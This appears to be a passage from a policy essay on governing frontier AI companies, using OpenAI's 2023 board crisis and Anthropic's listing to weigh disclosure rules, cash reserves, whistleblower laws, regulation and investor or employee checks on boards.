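The public learned of SoftBank's 2025 condition because SoftBank disclosed it to its shareholders, but the terms of OpenAI's 2024 round came out only through unnamed sources and leaked documents. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little. If developers had to disclose such conditions, an attorney general reviewing a restructuring could see what refusing it would cost the developer.

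Disclosure can also increase the pressure on a board. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees learned from the press that their share sale was in doubt, which gave them a reason to want Altman back.

A ban would go further, since it would have stopped SoftBank from cutting its second payment if OpenAI missed the restructuring deadline. But SoftBank could have promised $20 billion outright and made no commitment about the rest. OpenAI's directors would then have had no deadline to meet, though they would still have guessed that the other $20 billion depended on the restructuring. A ban would help more against terms requiring refunds of money already spent, like the one reported in the 2024 round.

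The ban would need careful wording, because almost every investment depends on directors authorising new shares. A company could limit the ban to penalties for specific decisions, such as dismissing the chief executive, keeping the existing legal structure or delaying a model. That version would have allowed Amazon's listing condition, which offered OpenAI money for going public but did not penalise it for staying private.

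### Two protections applied to November 2023

Suppose OpenAI had adopted two of these protections before it dismissed Altman. The first would have banned investments that depend on a named executive. The second would have guaranteed that the planned employee share sale went ahead at the $86 billion valuation whoever was chief executive, with OpenAI buying the shares if Thrive did not.

The ban would have changed very little. No one has shown that Thrive's offer contained a clause about Altman. Thrive had not yet sent the money, and it could have pulled out over the company's general loss of senior staff.

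The guarantee would have halved the financial incentive to want Altman back for an employee who could sell half of her vested units. If she held $2 million in units, OpenAI's valuation fell to $29 billion and the sale collapsed, her units would be worth about $674,000, a loss of $1.33 million. With the guarantee, she would get $1 million in cash and keep units worth $337,000, a loss of about $663,000.

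OpenAI would have needed up to $1 billion in cash to keep that promise. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the Harvard Law Review chapter, notes that much of Microsoft's investment was believed to consist of cloud computing credits, which cannot pay for employees' shares. Such a promise is therefore credible only if the company sets the cash aside beforehand.

Neither protection would have stopped Microsoft from offering jobs to OpenAI's staff or persuaded Brockman to stay. Employees who feared their research would end would still have had that reason to sign the letter, and those with cash from the sale could more easily have afforded to leave. Still, fewer people might have signed on the first day, and each signature encouraged others to sign.

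OpenAI's directors could have strengthened their position more by choosing Altman's successor before they removed him. A 2023 column in Business Standard criticised them for appointing one interim chief executive and then scrambling to announce another. Employees would have found it easier to imagine OpenAI without Altman if someone they trusted had been ready to run it.

### Ownership limits and cash reserves

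A rule against owning stock, like the one for Anthropic's trustees, can fail to cover people who control shares they do not own. Dario Amodei votes the shares held by two charities, according to Rijo.

Ownership limits also cannot ensure good judgment. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thought might preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

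A cash reserve lets directors refuse an investor's terms without running out of money. The company has to measure the reserve against what it would lose during a delayed release, when revenue would be lower. Suppose a developer has $18 billion in cash and normally loses $500 million a month. The reserve would last three years. If holding back a model reduced sales by $1 billion a month, the reserve would last one year.

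Anthropic now has a very large reserve. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand even before the money from its listing.

But executives can use up a reserve by promising the money to suppliers, and Anthropic's commitments to suppliers far exceed its cash. A stronger rule would require the Trust's consent before cash could fall below a set minimum. Even then, the cash would not help if the researchers left.

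### Who could enforce a company's mission

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School used Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to show how hard it is for founders to commit a company to an enforceable social purpose. He also warned policymakers that relying on AI companies to regulate themselves could be a fatal mistake (Tallarita, 2024). The main legal obstacle is that AI safety benefits everyone, but members of the public have no legal right to sue over a public benefit corporation's mission.

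A commentary in Fortune (2026), published just after the Musk trial, proposed that courts examine how a board makes decisions about AI safety. Under this "social business judgment standard", judges would ask whether the directors had taken the decision seriously, as they already do when a board sells a company. Companies would also audit their own compliance and report the results to a board committee of independent experts.

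A standard like this would give a cautious director a good reason to delay a vote until the company had finished its safety review, but it would have less effect on the final decision. At MPower, the student lender, the independent committee followed a careful process and still handed control to the company's lenders because MPower was running out of cash.

Congress could also let more people sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim damages. Shareholders would then bear more of the cost of a dangerous release, giving them a stronger financial reason to favour caution. But damages compensate victims only after the harm, and only if the company can pay.

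The attorneys general of California and Delaware have the strongest existing outside rights over a frontier developer's mission, through their agreements with OpenAI, but they can also agree to weaken those rights. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that if the structure makes it hard for OpenAI to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked for changes to the October 2025 agreement. Investors' reluctance to buy shares would then put pressure on the attorneys general, who are supposed to protect the mission.

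### What a stock market listing adds and removes

Listed companies must publish audited annual accounts, report their finances quarterly and file their most important contracts. WJLTA's *The LLM Public Offering* (2026), a law journal blog article, predicted that the first listing by an AI developer would expose its finances in a way no private funding round had required. Anthropic's filing included 33 exhibits, according to Rijo, though the company blacked out some of the most revealing figures.

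The disclosure rules apply to the company but not to everyone with power over it. In October 2026, loops pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not have to make public filings about its trust agreement.

Investors who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration document contained an important false statement. The company is generally liable for their losses even if it made an honest mistake. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can bring its own case.

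Lawsuits over false statements to investors make some governance promises easier to enforce. Anthropic has told investors that its trustees have no financial interest in the company. If a trustee secretly owned shares and the stock fell when this came out, investors could sue over the false statement, even if they had no right to enforce the trustee's independence directly.

Any compensation from a shareholder lawsuit would cover investors' losses, not harm to the public. The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage caution. If a company has told investors that a new model is on schedule and its directors then delay it for safety reasons, the share price may fall and shareholders may claim that the company misled them. Lawyers can reduce this risk by making the company's promises vaguer, but that also makes its safety commitments harder to enforce.

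Anthropic claims "controlled company" status under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from most of the exchange's requirements for board independence. Executives can then help choose the directors who supervise them, though investors can still sue the company over false statements.

### Whistleblower protections

Directors and regulators often depend on employees to tell them about dangers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with their directors at least quarterly, so a warning can reach the board even if executives would rather withhold it.

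SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not cover disclosures to journalists. A safety warning generally has to concern a catastrophic risk, which *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Reports of violations of SB 53 also qualify, but an employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face might not have met the threshold for a safety warning.

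Federal law offers AI employees no general whistleblower protection. Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double their lost pay.

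The bill was still in committee in June 2026. That month, its sponsors Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions.

Double back pay may not fully compensate an employee who earns most of her money from shares. Suppose an employee with a $300,000 salary loses her job for a year and misses a chance to sell $5 million of stock. Double back pay would give her $600,000. If the shares then fell by half, missing the sale would cost her $2.5 million, unless a court ordered the company to compensate her for that too.

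Laws against retaliation may help a former employee if the company excludes her from a share sale because she gave a warning. OpenAI's old exit agreements allowed such exclusions. She would still have to prove that the warning was the reason. Sayidali and colleagues raise this difficulty over the safety executive whom OpenAI fired in early 2026, because outsiders can rarely establish why a company dismissed someone. These laws also do little if a company postpones a sale for everyone, or if an employee stays quiet because she expects a warning to lower the share price.

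### Tallarita's case for government oversight

Drawing on Altman's dismissal, Tallarita (2023) argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down. Board Agenda (2023) reported his view that good corporate governance can help during a transition but cannot replace public control of catastrophic risks for long. He has compared the effort needed for AI safety to that of controlling nuclear proliferation and biological hazards.

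OpenAI and Anthropic give their executives much of the power over releases. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to refer such decisions to the board. A law that makes companies report dangers directly to a regulator does not depend on directors hearing about them.

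Public rules can also reduce the business a company loses by being cautious. A board that delays a model on its own may lose customers to competitors. If every developer has to complete the same test, customers can't switch to one that skipped it, and investors have less reason to punish a company for waiting.

PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. In September, senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, prompted largely by an Anthropic researcher's resignation, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. In November, the technology coalition Chamber of Progress called on the new Congress to set safety standards, according to Dille's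 *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (2026).

The best objection to Tallarita is that governments can also push companies towards danger. In early 2026, the US government penalised Anthropic for refusing to let it use the company's AI for all lawful purposes, including fully autonomous weapons. A company without independent judgment might have agreed. The objection is a good reason to keep strong boards alongside regulation, which Tallarita accepts for the transition, but it does not show that boards are enough without regulators.

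### Paying staff and suppliers differently

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests changing how companies pay the employees and suppliers it calls "superstakeholders". One option is that a company could give employees more shares if it meets safety goals and fewer if it has an accident.

Such an incentive would have to be large compared with the shares employees already own. Suppose an engineer owns 10,000 shares worth $83 each. She will receive another 1,200 in three years if there is no serious accident, but only 500 if there is one. An accident would cost her 700 shares, worth about $58,000. If a rushed release raised the share price by 20%, she would gain $166,000 on the shares she already has.

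The chapter identifies two other difficulties. First, safety is hard to measure, so whoever judges it would control people's pay. The chapter suggests having an outside referee, similar to Anthropic's Trust, judge it. Second, some dangers may appear decades after an employee has received her shares, and few people would accept a job that made them wait that long for their shares.

Another option is to pay staff and suppliers in cash raised through special kinds of debt. With one type of bond, the company would not have to repay investors if it met its social goals. Another type would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, which would dilute the existing owners. Either would discourage shareholders from pressing for a change of mission, but according to the chapter, too few investors would probably buy this debt.

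The chapter's theory is weakest in its evidence about motive, and the chapter acknowledges that it "can only speculate" about what happened inside OpenAI in 2023. Its proposals would still reduce the financial pressure, however much of the revolt that pressure explains. The chapter concludes that these proposals are unlikely to be enough, and that people who see AI as a serious threat should not leave the problem to private companies.

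### Investors and staff as a check on the board

All these protections would also help a bad board stay in charge. A board that chooses its own members and owns no shares has little to lose from a mistake. The Harvard Law Review chapter suggests that OpenAI's distance from investors may have made it harder for the directors to foresee how staff and Microsoft would react.

Fried and his co-author Reiter argue that the 2023 crisis showed the danger of insulating directors from investors. According to Governance Intelligence, they note that the dismissal threatened OpenAI's funding, partnerships and staff, and that several prominent safety researchers later left. They compare the case with Ben & Jerry's, where Unilever agreed in 2000 to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors, an arrangement that eventually broke down.

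The paper summarised in Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk* favours a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of investors remove a company's mission guardian. It warns that regulators should not expect most companies to install a guardian without a kill switch. Investors who can remove directors in an emergency may be more willing to fund a company that gives its directors a lot of freedom the rest of the time.

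Soon after the crisis, the business school IMD made a related criticism, saying the dismissal was self-defeating and would make it hard for people with serious concerns about AI safety to be heard. That was partly right, given how many safety researchers left OpenAI, but it was too pessimistic about the board, since OpenAI's safety committee has since requested two model delays.

The case for letting investors overrule directors is strong if the directors are incompetent or act without explaining themselves. It is much weaker if the directors are holding back a profitable but dangerous model, because the investors voting on whether to remove them would profit from its release. Requiring a very large majority to overrule directors reduces this problem, but does not solve it if almost every investor wants the model on sale.

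Employees are a better check in one respect, because they understand the technology and may see a danger before the directors do. They have also used their influence to promote safety. In 2025, former OpenAI employees campaigned to keep the nonprofit in control, and in 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic called for government limits on the speed of AI development.

A waiting period could preserve this check while giving directors time to make their case. Suppose OpenAI's employees could have reversed Altman's dismissal with 85% of the vote, but only after 60 days. About 97% of them signed the letter, so they would easily have met that threshold that week. The directors would then have had two months to explain why they no longer trusted him. But the delay would have helped only if enough employees had stayed at OpenAI instead of accepting Microsoft's offer.
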